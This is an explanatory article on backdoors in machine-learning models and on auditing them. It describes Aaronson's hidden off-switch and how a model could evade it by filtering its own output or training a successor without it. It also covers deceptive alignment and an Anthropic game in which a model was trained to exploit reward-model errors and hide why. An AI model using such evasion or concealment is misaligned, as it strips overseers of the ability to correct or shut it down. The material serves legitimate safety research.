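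A network could also have important properties that nobody can explain, even if nobody hid anything. *Theory and AI Alignment*, by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discusses a question about this from Paul Christiano, then of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. In a random network with 2n input bits and n outputs, where each output is as likely to be negative as positive, a given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 1/2^n. There are 2^(2n) inputs, so about 2^n of them should do this. It would be a remarkable coincidence if none did.

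Christiano conjectures that whenever a network has this property, there is a short, checkable argument that gives strong evidence that it does. If so, a surprising fact about a network's behaviour would leave some evidence in its structure, though that evidence might still be hard to find. The conjecture remains open, and Aaronson is sceptical of it. He suspects that such networks may usually have the property for a "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason".

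### An off-switch that the model cannot find

The people who train an AI model could also use a hidden trigger to control it. Aaronson imagines a model that shuts itself down when it receives the instruction "ROSEBUD456". If its makers hid this behaviour cryptographically in the weights, the model could not find the instruction by inspecting them, unless it had an astronomical amount of time. A model that resisted shutdown would therefore be unable to identify the input it had to block.

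The theorems don't yet provide such a switch for a modern language model. The random-feature proof doesn't cover such models, and the iO construction requires too much computation. Aaronson mentions "technical issues" that Gunn, Christ and Vafa pointed out in the 2022 paper, and thinks more work is needed.

An undetectable switch might also be easy to disable. Aaronson gives the example of a model that, without knowing the secret instruction, wraps itself in a second program that watches its output and replaces anything that looks like a command to shut down. The model could also train a new model with the same goals but without the switch. Aaronson therefore proposes that researchers aim instead for a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up abilities it would otherwise keep. Nobody has yet settled how to define that precisely.

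A hidden off-switch would also create a problem for outside auditors. The developer could demonstrate the switch by using it, but this would not show that the model had no other hidden triggers. An auditor who accepted the switch as a safety mechanism would have to take the developer's word for that.

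## Catching or removing hidden behaviour without finding it first

The bank may be unable to tell whether its untrustworthy loan classifier has a backdoor. But a backdoor does no harm until somebody uses it, and when a customer submits an altered application, the bank has the trigger. It can then try to check whether that particular application sets off hidden behaviour. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable don't rule this out, because they concern an auditor who has the model but no suspicious input.

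*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes a static check, which examines the model alone, from a dynamic check, which examines the model on a given input. The bank could also skip detection and process every application in a way that would stop a trigger from working.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study dynamic checks as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The functions in the game give yes-or-no answers and must come from an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

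1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f and the distribution that ordinary inputs come from.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender has the function's full description, can run it on random inputs, and must accept or reject the input.

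The defender wins by accepting the ordinary input or rejecting the trigger, so guessing wins half the time.

It is crucial that the attacker must choose f before learning the trigger, x\*. Suppose that every function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger first, they could pick an f that answers yes only to x\*, and an f\* that answers yes only to some other random input. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would then almost always receive a function and an unrelated input that gets a no, and could only guess. Under the actual rules, the randomly chosen trigger will hardly ever be the one input to which f answers yes. The altered function, f\*, must then answer yes to x\*, so the defender can win almost every time by rejecting any input that gets a yes.

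Another limit of the game is its random trigger, which fits an attacker who wants one particular applicant from the usual pool approved. It fits the bank's supplier less well, because the supplier designs triggers that almost never occur among ordinary applications.

### How flexible the functions are

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function matching each possible pattern of answers.

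For example, one class contains every rule of the form "approve if income is between a and b". With two applicants who earn $30,000 and $50,000, these rules can approve both, neither, or either one alone, so all four patterns are possible. If a third applicant earns $70,000, no rule can approve the applicants earning $30,000 and $70,000 while rejecting the one earning $50,000. The same problem arises with any three incomes, so the VC dimension of this class is 2. A class of lookup tables that can store any answer to each of 1,000 inputs has a VC dimension of 1,000. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

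Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε

or one half if that is higher. For the income rules with ε = 1/1,000, this is between 97% and 99.95%. In general, the defender can win almost every time exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. If a network had a VC dimension of a billion, the lower figure would reach 97% only if the backdoor affected no more than one ordinary input in 500 billion.

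Flexible classes favour the attacker. With a lookup table, the attacker can change one answer without changing the others, and the others give no hint of what the changed one should be. With an income rule, the attacker can't reject one applicant in the middle of the range without also rejecting everyone on one side of them.

### Retraining and voting

The defender's winning strategy is to work out what the original function would have answered, using the suspect function's answers to other inputs. With ε = 1/1,000, it goes as follows:

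1. Run the suspect function on 200 random inputs and record its answers.
2. Train a new function on those answers and use it to predict the answer to the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh random inputs, and take a majority vote of the predictions.
4. Reject the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's own answer.

Here the defender uses distillation, the method rivals use to copy a model, to make copies without the backdoor. The altered function differs from the original on at most one input in 1,000, so a batch of 200 has at most a 20% chance of including such an input. Most of the new functions are therefore trained only on answers that match the original's.

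A larger batch would make each new function more accurate but also more likely to pick up the backdoor. With 200 inputs, the best learning method makes a wrong prediction at most about d/200 of the time, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions being learned. This limit is 1% for the income rules, but for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

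That learning method can take exponential time, so the defence is not yet practical. But if a class has an efficient learning method, the defender can use that instead, as long as ε is small enough. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

Christiano and colleagues also describe an alternative to retraining. The defender draws one function at random from those close to the suspect function, with closer ones more likely, and compares the two functions' answers. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but the defender needs only one draw. For a neural network, the defender might be able to approximate this by making small random changes to the existing weights, which would take much less computation than training many new models.

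### When an efficient defender cannot win

Christiano and colleagues' second theorem shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all polynomial-size circuits. This is true even though the defender has the complete circuit and may be looking at the trigger itself.

The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to give each input a fixed answer that looks random. The original function f is an obfuscated program containing this key. After x\* is picked at random, the attacker "punctures" the key, changing it so that it still gives the right answer for every other input but doesn't reveal the answer for x\*. The altered function f\* is an obfuscated program containing the punctured key and, for x\* alone, the opposite of the right answer.

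Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can't tell f from f\* by comparing both with a third program. Like f\*, that program contains the punctured key, but its stored answer to x\* is correct.

- The third program gives the same answers as f to every input, so iO hides the difference between them.
- The third program differs from f\* only in one stored bit. To know which bit is right, the defender would need the original answer to x\*, which the punctured key conceals.

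Since f and f\* disagree on only one input, a defender with unlimited time would almost always win by retraining and voting. An efficient defender can't use that strategy, because no efficient method can learn a pseudorandom function from examples.

The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works on every circuit a supplier might submit. It doesn't show that every useful product can hide a trigger in this way, because a real loan classifier is nothing like a pseudorandom function. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. Under a cryptographic assumption, a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot in general separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The paper concludes that auditors need access to the model's internals, such as its weights.

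### Checking an input without relearning the function

For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, in which each answer leads to another question or to a final answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, only 1/2^k of them reach a leaf that comes after k different questions.

A tree with few leaves can't send many inputs to very deep leaves. If it has 1,000 leaves, the leaves that each receive at most one input in 100,000 together receive at most 1% of all inputs. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of questions to single them out. Christiano and colleagues prove that if f and f\* disagree on fewer than one input in 10 billion, the trigger must reach such a rare leaf in at least one of the two trees. The trigger was picked at random after the attacker had chosen f, so it is unlikely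 to reach a rare leaf in f and very probably reaches one in f\*.

The defender can therefore run the tree once and reject the input if reaching a leaf took 17 or more different questions, since 2^17 is about 131,000. With this strategy, the defender wins at least 99% of the time. It needs no examples or retraining, whereas learning such a tree takes many examples, and nobody appears to know an efficient way to do it from random examples alone.

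Christiano and colleagues call a check like this "mechanistic", because it uses how the function computed its answer. They have few other examples, and one obvious extension fails. In a circuit built from logic gates, a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of signals. Suppose a backdoor activates only when the first 99 bits of an input are all 1. A plain version of the circuit would have a part that switches on for one input in 2^99, which would stand out. But Thomas Read showed how to rewrite such a circuit so that every gate receives every combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. The backdoor still works, but no single gate behaves unusually when it activates, so a defender might have to rewrite the circuit before checking it.

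### A model that conceals its own aims

Christiano and colleagues also studied backdoors because an AI model might work out during training what its trainers want, behave accordingly, and then pursue different aims once it sees signs that training is over. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. In the game, f is a model that always cooperates, f\* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input containing those signs. The training process takes the attacker's place, since nobody plants the behaviour.

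The first theorem seems encouraging here, because if a model's deception survived training, ε is probably small enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to win. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the model would often have misbehaved during training, and training would have corrected it. This assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

But the Alignment Research Center doubts that the winning strategy would work on such a model. Retraining and voting works in the game because the trigger is random, while a deceptive model's trigger depends on careful reasoning about its situation. Training a new model from scratch may also recreate the deception, since a similar process produced it. Looking for a more "normal" model close to the suspect one could fail too, because planning towards a goal may be the kind of general strategy that such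 methods favour. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic checks, which might spot the part of a model that concludes that training is over.

They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits in their second theorem. However, trained networks are already hard to read, so a looser version is more plausible.

Records of how a model was trained might restore some of the information that obfuscation removes. In the proof of the second theorem, a defender who had the attacker's original key could win easily by computing the right answer to the suspicious input and comparing it with the function's answer. Similarly, an auditor might be able to use a model's training data and earlier versions to understand behaviour that they can't understand from the final weights. This idea is unproven, and the Alignment Research Center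 proposes testing it with a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computations.

Training records would help a developer worried about its own model more than a customer worried about a dishonest supplier. The developer already has the records and no reason to falsify them, but a supplier who had planted a backdoor could withhold the incriminating parts. Even accurate records of the data and training steps would not reveal a backdoor planted through the random numbers used in training, though Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) point out that the customer could prevent this by supplying those numbers itself.

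### Drowning out the trigger with noise

The same 2022 paper proposes a way to neutralise small triggers without detecting them. The bank makes many copies of each application, adds random noise to the numbers in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them, and averages the scores. If a trigger depends on the exact last digits of the loan amount, few of the noisy copies will contain it.

Suppose that scores range from −1 to 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For any two applications x and x′, the averaged scores differ by at most

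(e√2 / σ) × the distance between x and x′

where e√2 is about 3.84. If σ is 10 and the trigger changes an application by a distance of 1, it can move the score by at most 0.38. This holds whatever the supplier has done to the classifier. The number of copies needed to estimate the average to a given precision doesn't depend on how many numbers an application contains.

The noise also blurs real differences between applicants, so it can make the classifier less accurate. If the correct score changes only gradually as the application's details change, the extra error is at most proportional to σ. The bank can measure the loss by testing the method on past applications.

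To choose σ, the bank needs to know how large a trigger could be. If the trigger changed the application by a distance of 10, the formula would allow the score to move by 3.84, which is more than the score's whole range and so guarantees nothing. A supplier who knows σ can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that adding an error-correcting code to their signature backdoor would let it survive noise much smaller than the trigger. The bank could add more noise, but enough noise would make the classifier useless.

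### Training the model further

A buyer might try to remove a backdoor by training the model a little more on trusted data. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce those errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can make any neural network immune to further training by the buyer. The supplier converts it into a network of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives exactly the same answers. The new network has enough redundancy that slightly changing any single weight doesn't affect its output. Gradient descent therefore leaves every weight unchanged, whatever data the buyer uses and however long the training lasts.

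A buyer who checked would see that the weights had not changed, and would have good reason to reject the model. The result therefore doesn't show that a backdoor can survive further training without arousing suspicion.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

A dishonest supplier can also defeat the noise method by corrupting a whole region of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a supplier that sells a tax authority a model to flag fraudulent returns, but has secretly made the model never flag certain people. If the model clears every return that closely resembles a favoured person's, adding a little noise to that person's return won't get it flagged. These returns can still be such a small share of the total that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

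Their solution is to question the model about inputs far from the suspicious one and work out the answer from those. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and is harmless if there are none. The idea comes from research in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 27 + 58, a user can pick a random number, such as 41, and ask for three other results:

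27 + 41 = 68, 58 − 41 = 17, 68 + 17 = 85

The three answers are all right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ is about 0.61. If the user repeats this with new random numbers, the majority answer will almost certainly be 85, even if the program always gets 27 + 58 wrong.

A malicious supplier would choose where its model fails, and could make it give wrong answers to every question that involves 27. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose their questions so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs will probably answer each of them correctly.

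Their simplest method applies when the correct answers follow a straight line. Suppose the right price for an order is always $12 a unit, but the supplier has made a pricing model return $0 for exactly 70 units. The buyer asks for the prices of 20 and 50 units, gets $240 and $600, and extends the line through those points to get $840 for 70 units. Repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median protects against an occasional wrong answer. If each input contains n numbers instead of one, the method picks two random points on a straight line through the input being checked.

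The method needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take at least about n examples. But extending a line magnifies small errors, by a factor of up to 20n in the theorem. If each input has ten numbers and the model is accurate to within one cent on nearly all inputs, the corrected answers would be accurate to within $2. The supplier can still shift an answer within that margin. A refined version, which uses some labelled data, prevents the supplier from shifting the average answer, provided that errors in the real data are not malicious.

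When the rule follows a curve, the buyer asks about more points and fits a curve through them. The magnification grows very quickly with the complexity of the curve. For a polynomial of degree k in n numbers, the proven bound is roughly (nk²)^k, ignoring constant factors. For a cubic rule on ten numbers, that is about 729,000.

A third method produces a complete clean model for certain rules with yes-or-no inputs, including decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of inputs. Each such rule is a weighted sum of a limited number of patterns, and each pattern depends on whether an odd or even number of particular inputs are "yes". The buyer queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from trusted data. The supplier has almost no influence on the result, because querying any sufficiently accurate model would produce the same patterns.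 The method is faster than any known way of learning such rules from random examples alone. However, the theorem requires the suspect model to be extremely accurate, with at most one error in 14,400 cases when there are 20 inputs.

These methods let the attacker choose the suspicious input, which the Alignment Research Center's game does not. But they need the correct answers to follow a simple rule, and few people would expect loan defaults or tax fraud to follow a rule as simple as a straight line. The guarantees also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. A buyer can test the model's accuracy on a sample, but often has to assume that the rule is simple.

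Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can help in every case. If the correct answers have no pattern, the buyer can't use the suspect model's answer to one question to work out the right answer to another, and might as well train a new model on trusted data. They describe their results as preliminary, and leave open whether a backdoor can also be removed when the correct answers follow broader kinds of rule that are common in real data.

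## Whether the theory still holds and what it costs to use

Most of these limits on inspection depend on the assumption that certain problems are computationally hard. In late 2026, AI systems found faster ways to solve several problems that researchers had thought hard. Some of the limits also require obfuscation that still takes too much computation to run in practice.

### What each result assumes

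| Result | What must be hard | Effect of the late-2026 discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No virtual black-box obfuscator works for every program | Nothing | None |
| Checksum backdoor (auditor can only test) | Nothing | None |
| Signature backdoor (auditor can only test) | Forging a digital signature | Some signature schemes may be weaker, but others remain |
| Random Fourier features backdoor (auditor has the weights) | Continuous learning with errors | None known |
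| ReLU backdoor (auditor has the weights) | Detecting sparse principal components | None known |
| Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor (auditor has the weights) | Nothing for undetectability, but a lattice problem to keep outsiders from exploiting it | None known |
| General-purpose iO, as constructed by Jain and colleagues | Four problems, including one on elliptic curves | The elliptic-curve problem is in some doubt |
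| Backdoors hidden by iO, and circuits that no efficient defender can protect | Whatever the iO method needs, plus one-way functions | Same as for iO |

Of the backdoors that rely on an assumption, the signature backdoor relies on the weakest, since any one-way function is enough. If AI broke one signature scheme, a supplier could switch to another. Even if every scheme failed, the supplier could return to the checksum version, and an auditor who could only run tests would be no better off, because mathematical insight wouldn't help them guess a random number.

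Continuous learning with errors is the problem of detecting Gaussian pancakes. Bruna, Regev and colleagues proved that a fast way to detect them would give a fast quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices of any shape.

Detecting sparse principal components means deciding whether a cloud of points is slightly stretched in a hidden direction that involves only a few of its many coordinates. (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* names this problem as the basis of both white-box constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, but only the ReLU one uses it.) Part of the evidence that it is hard comes from the planted clique problem. In this problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair of people in a network are friends. Someone may then have secretly made all the members of one group friends with one another, and the task is to tell whether this happened. In 2013 Quentin Berthet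 and Philippe Rigollet showed that an efficient test for sparse components would, in some settings, also detect planted cliques.

Nobody knows an efficient way to detect a planted group with far fewer than √n members in a network of n people. Examining every group of about 2 log n people can detect one, but it takes about n^(log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. A network of 1,000 people has about 10^41 groups of 20 to examine.

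The iO construction relies on four problems being hard even for attackers with more than polynomial time, so a moderately fast attack could do more damage to it than to the other results.

### What the faster 3-SAT algorithm changes

A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it in October 2026.

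Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input, and the result has a machine-checked proof. According to Cook (2026), a simpler refutation was available a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

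The security proof for iO assumes much less than ETH did. It needs only some fixed ε above zero for which every attack takes at least

2^(λ^ε)

steps, where λ is the security parameter. If ε is ½, the exponent is just √λ. The next table shows why a 2^(o(n)) algorithm can coexist with such an assumption. It gives the exponent for four running times, so an entry of 100 means 2^100 steps, and uses n/log n as a simple example of o(n).

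| Problem size n | 2^n | 2^(n/log n) | 2^(√n) | n^(log n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 102 | 32 | 100 |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 4,096 | 256 | 256 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 52,429 | 1,024 | 400 |

In the bottom row, an attack that takes 2^(n/log n) steps is far faster than trying every possibility, but it still takes 2^52,429 steps. The assumption with ε = ½ requires only that attacks take at least 2^1,024 steps, and the gap widens as n grows. To refute the assumption for every ε, an attack's exponent would eventually have to fall below every fixed power of n. An n^(log n) attack does this because it takes 2^((log n)²) steps.

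Turning a cryptographic problem into 3-SAT also makes it larger. Suppose a program hides a 128-bit key, and checking a guess takes a circuit of 30,000 gates. The usual conversion gives every gate its own variable, so n is about 30,000. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log n) steps would need about 2^2,000 steps, whereas guessing the key takes at most 2^128 guesses.

In any case, nobody could benefit from the known algorithm's speed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

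The refutation has had more effect on problems that convert into 3-SAT-like form without growing much. At the end of October, researchers in Bochum published a subexponential algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, as reported by kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. A discrete logarithm is the number a that turns a known g into a known g^a, and much of today's encryption depends on its being hard to find. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a similar attack on some versions of learning with errors, which ChatGPT derived with a lot of prompting from Smart. Its running time is

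2^(O(N/√log N))

where N measures the size of the converted problem. This exponent is also larger than N^ε for any ε below 1, once N is large enough. Smart's paper rules out a practical crossover with existing attacks because the 3-SAT methods need such astronomical sizes.

Cryptographers are also finding ways to rely on weaker hardness assumptions. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for obfuscating programs that take inputs of any length and come with a proof of equivalence in a certain formal system. Earlier methods for such programs required an underlying iO that resists subexponential attacks. The new method needs only resistance to polynomial-time attacks, along with other standard assumptions. It still requires an underlying iO, however, and Jain and colleagues' version relies on subexponential hardness.

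### Structured and unstructured lattices

Lattice cryptography uses large grids of numbers. In an unstructured lattice the numbers are independent, so a grid of four rows and four columns contains 16 of them. A structured lattice reuses a few numbers in a regular pattern:

```
a  -d  -c  -b
b   a  -d  -c
c   b   a  -d
d   c   b   a
```

The first column of a block determines the other columns, so for a block with 256 columns, a program stores 256 numbers instead of 65,536. The arithmetic is also faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US encryption and signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers, both use blocks of this kind.

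On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had seen the work two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm takes about

n^(poly(k) × log n)

steps, where n is the size of each block, k is the lattice's rank (how many blocks it uses in each direction), and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, this is an n^(log n) attack. So, unlike the 3-SAT result, it does refute subexponential hardness, but only for certain structured problems and only against quantum computers.

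The attack is useless at the key sizes used in practice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by raising the rank k, which makes the attack much slower. Aaronson, whose comments appear in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, thinks the attack's importance for encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can make it slow down less as k grows. CIRG estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards, though it expects the attack to improve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises companies that already use the standards to do nothing for now.

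The results for unstructured lattices were better. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on the mainstream systems that use them. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that three companion papers strengthened confidence in these lattices. A failed search for attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, but CIRG considers the findings meaningful support for unstructured systems.

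The backdoor and iO results mostly depend on this safer kind:

- **Random Fourier features.** The proof starts from problems on general lattices, with no repeating pattern.
- **Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor.** The network's first layer is a grid of independent random numbers, so an outsider looking for matching inputs faces an unstructured problem.
- **iO from four assumptions.** Jain and colleagues use ordinary learning with errors, which is unstructured.

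Anthropic's algorithm therefore doesn't help an auditor against any of them. It could matter for a future practical obfuscator whose designers chose structured lattices for speed, as ML-KEM's designers did.

Attacks on unstructured problems have made some progress too. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm for learning with errors that takes 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps for some choices of modulus and error size. This result is also consistent with subexponential hardness. The exponent hardly shrinks, because ln ln n is only about 1.9 when n is 1,000 and 2.6 when n is a million.

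### The doubt about elliptic curves

The elliptic-curve assumption is the most vulnerable part of the iO construction. Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms quickly could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem that the construction relies on. A large quantum computer could do this in polynomial time with the algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994, so the construction was never secure against quantum attack. Jain, Lin and Sahai later removed the need for the learning-with-errors assumption, but they still needed elliptic curves.

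The Bochum algorithm does not refute this assumption, which can still hold with ε below ⅓. The construction uses pairs of groups linked by an operation called a pairing, which also lets an attacker move the discrete logarithm problem from the curve to an ordinary finite field. The number field sieve then takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps for an n-bit field, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Cryptographers who relied on these groups had therefore already accepted an attack that scales better than 2^(n/log n).

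An unpublished discovery is harder to assess. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected algorithms, but it says the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

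One cryptographer infers that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, based on a list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency wants agencies to look for in their systems. But *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight reads the same list as an inventory checklist, so the list is weak evidence for that inference.

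If the inference is right, the consequences for iO depend on how the attack scales. Larger curves might restore security if the attack is only somewhat faster than earlier ones. A polynomial-time attack that also worked on curves with pairings would make one of the four assumptions false, and the theorem would no longer show that iO exists. iO might still be possible through some other construction.

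The obvious replacement would use only lattices, but none of the candidates is as well founded. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) observe that all of them rely on new, non-standard assumptions, "many of which are known to be broken". They also show that, if learning with errors is subexponentially hard, a sufficiently secure method for obfuscating pseudorandom functions alone would be enough to give iO for all circuits.

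### What hiding a trigger costs

A supplier can afford the signature backdoor today. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a large neural network could include the signature check with little overhead. Its main cost is room in the input. A typical elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, or 512 bits. If AI weakened elliptic curves, the supplier could use a signature built from hash functions, which Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, considers more resistant to AI than lattices because they have less of a pattern. (Ben-Sasson runs a company that uses hash-based methods.)

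Hash-based signatures are much longer. The shortest in the US standard is 7,856 bytes, or 62,848 bits. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, so the supplier could still hide the signature in it by storing one bit per value.

General-purpose iO requires far more computing resources. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, implemented the 2013 method of Garg and colleagues and measured how the size and speed of the obfuscated programs changed with the circuit. They found the method "far away from being practical", with much room for improvement.

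A supplier can obfuscate a very small program without a sophisticated method, by running it on every possible input and publishing a table of the answers. The table depends only on what the program does, so it satisfies the definition of iO perfectly. It has about a million rows for 20-bit inputs, but would fill about 2.3 billion gigabytes for 64-bit inputs with yes-or-no answers.

Machina iO, a team connected with the Ethereum Foundation, set out to get beyond this limit. Its roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating and running programs with inputs of at least 64 bits by the third quarter of 2026. Inputs of 64 bits would still be small, since the example function `is_balanced` would need 67 bits to handle every string of 20 digits.

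The roadmap doesn't show whether the team met the target. It was 10% complete and still listed first-quarter work as in progress. The team's cost estimates make success by September look unlikely. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, last revised June 2026) addresses a major bottleneck in earlier methods. Those methods start from functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of some encrypted data and nothing else. To turn this into iO, they repeat the encryption step for every input bit. Diamond iO replaces the repetition with matrix multiplication, which makes this part at least 2^118 times faster by the paper's estimate.

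After that improvement, the conversion accounts for less than 10^-31 per cent of the estimated time to run an obfuscated program. Decryption takes nearly all the rest. If the conversion took only a billionth of a second, the run would take more than 10^24 seconds, over a million times the age of the universe. Diamond iO also depends on new assumptions, including one called all-product learning with errors. Suegami and colleagues argue that it avoids a known attack.

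No theorem shows that iO has to be this slow. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, studied how much larger an obfuscated circuit has to be than the original. They proved that if efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, an efficient iO method must sometimes add at least

Ω(s/log s)

gates to a circuit of s gates. For a million gates, s/log s is about 50,000, or 5%, although the formula leaves out a constant factor. Under that assumption obfuscation can't be free, but the proven minimum is tiny compared with what current methods cost.

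For an auditor in 2026, a hidden signature check is therefore a realistic threat, but a trigger protected by general-purpose iO is not. A supplier could also feasibly use the random Fourier features backdoor, which only changes how it draws some random numbers, but few commercial models use random Fourier features. The auditor should insist on seeing the weights or code, where a signature check is visible.

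### What a broken assumption would give an auditor

An AI that could solve unstructured lattice problems efficiently would let an auditor detect the hidden layers in the random Fourier features backdoor. If an AI broke the assumptions behind an iO method, the method would lose its guarantee, and the AI might also be able to recover the secrets inside programs that used it.

The same discovery could harm the auditor's client. Suppose the bank's classifier has a backdoor that checks for a signature, and AI breaks the signature scheme. An auditor with the weights could then forge a signature, set off the backdoor and demonstrate what it does. But anyone who had stolen the weights could also use the backdoor, which previously only the supplier could do. Other safeguards would weaken too, because companies use signatures to prove that a software update is genuine, and an auditor might use one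 to prove that the product on sale is the one that passed inspection.

Independent auditors may also be slow to benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their new findings and are not publishing their methods. They are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. An auditor who asked a commercial model to break the cryptography in a suspicious product might get a refusal, even with the owner's permission.

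Auditors can prepare for later discoveries by keeping an exact copy of everything they inspect. Spies may already be recording encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them one day. Similarly, an auditor could search archived weights for a backdoor once the assumption that kept it hidden had failed. The search would come too late to prevent earlier harm, but it could still reveal which supplier had planted the backdoor.

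## Auditing trained models for hidden aims

The strongest theoretical backdoors require a supplier to build in a secret deliberately and protect it with random layers or indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The language models on sale in 2026 come from ordinary training, so a hidden aim in one should be easier to find. Researchers have tested whether auditors can find such aims by giving them models with a known secret.

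### A model trained to keep a secret

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 game of this kind. One group of researchers gave a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a hidden aim. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the first group had trained it.

The aim was to please reward models. A reward model is an AI that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in imitation of human judgement, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The researchers planted the aim as follows:

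1. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate.
2. They trained Haiku on AI-written documents, made to look like blog posts, papers and webinar transcripts, that described these errors as real. This did not by itself make the model exploit them.
3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
4. Alongside this, they trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

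The finished model also exploited the five errors left out of step 3 and new ones that the researchers told it about during testing. Nothing linked the 52 behaviours except the model's belief that they would score well. This is good evidence that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Each team began by investigating freely. The organisers then revealed one of the 52 behaviours and asked the team to identify its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that could search a representative sample of the training data answered correctly, while the fourth, which had no training data, failed. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents that revealed the cause in 90 minutes.

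### What gave the secret away

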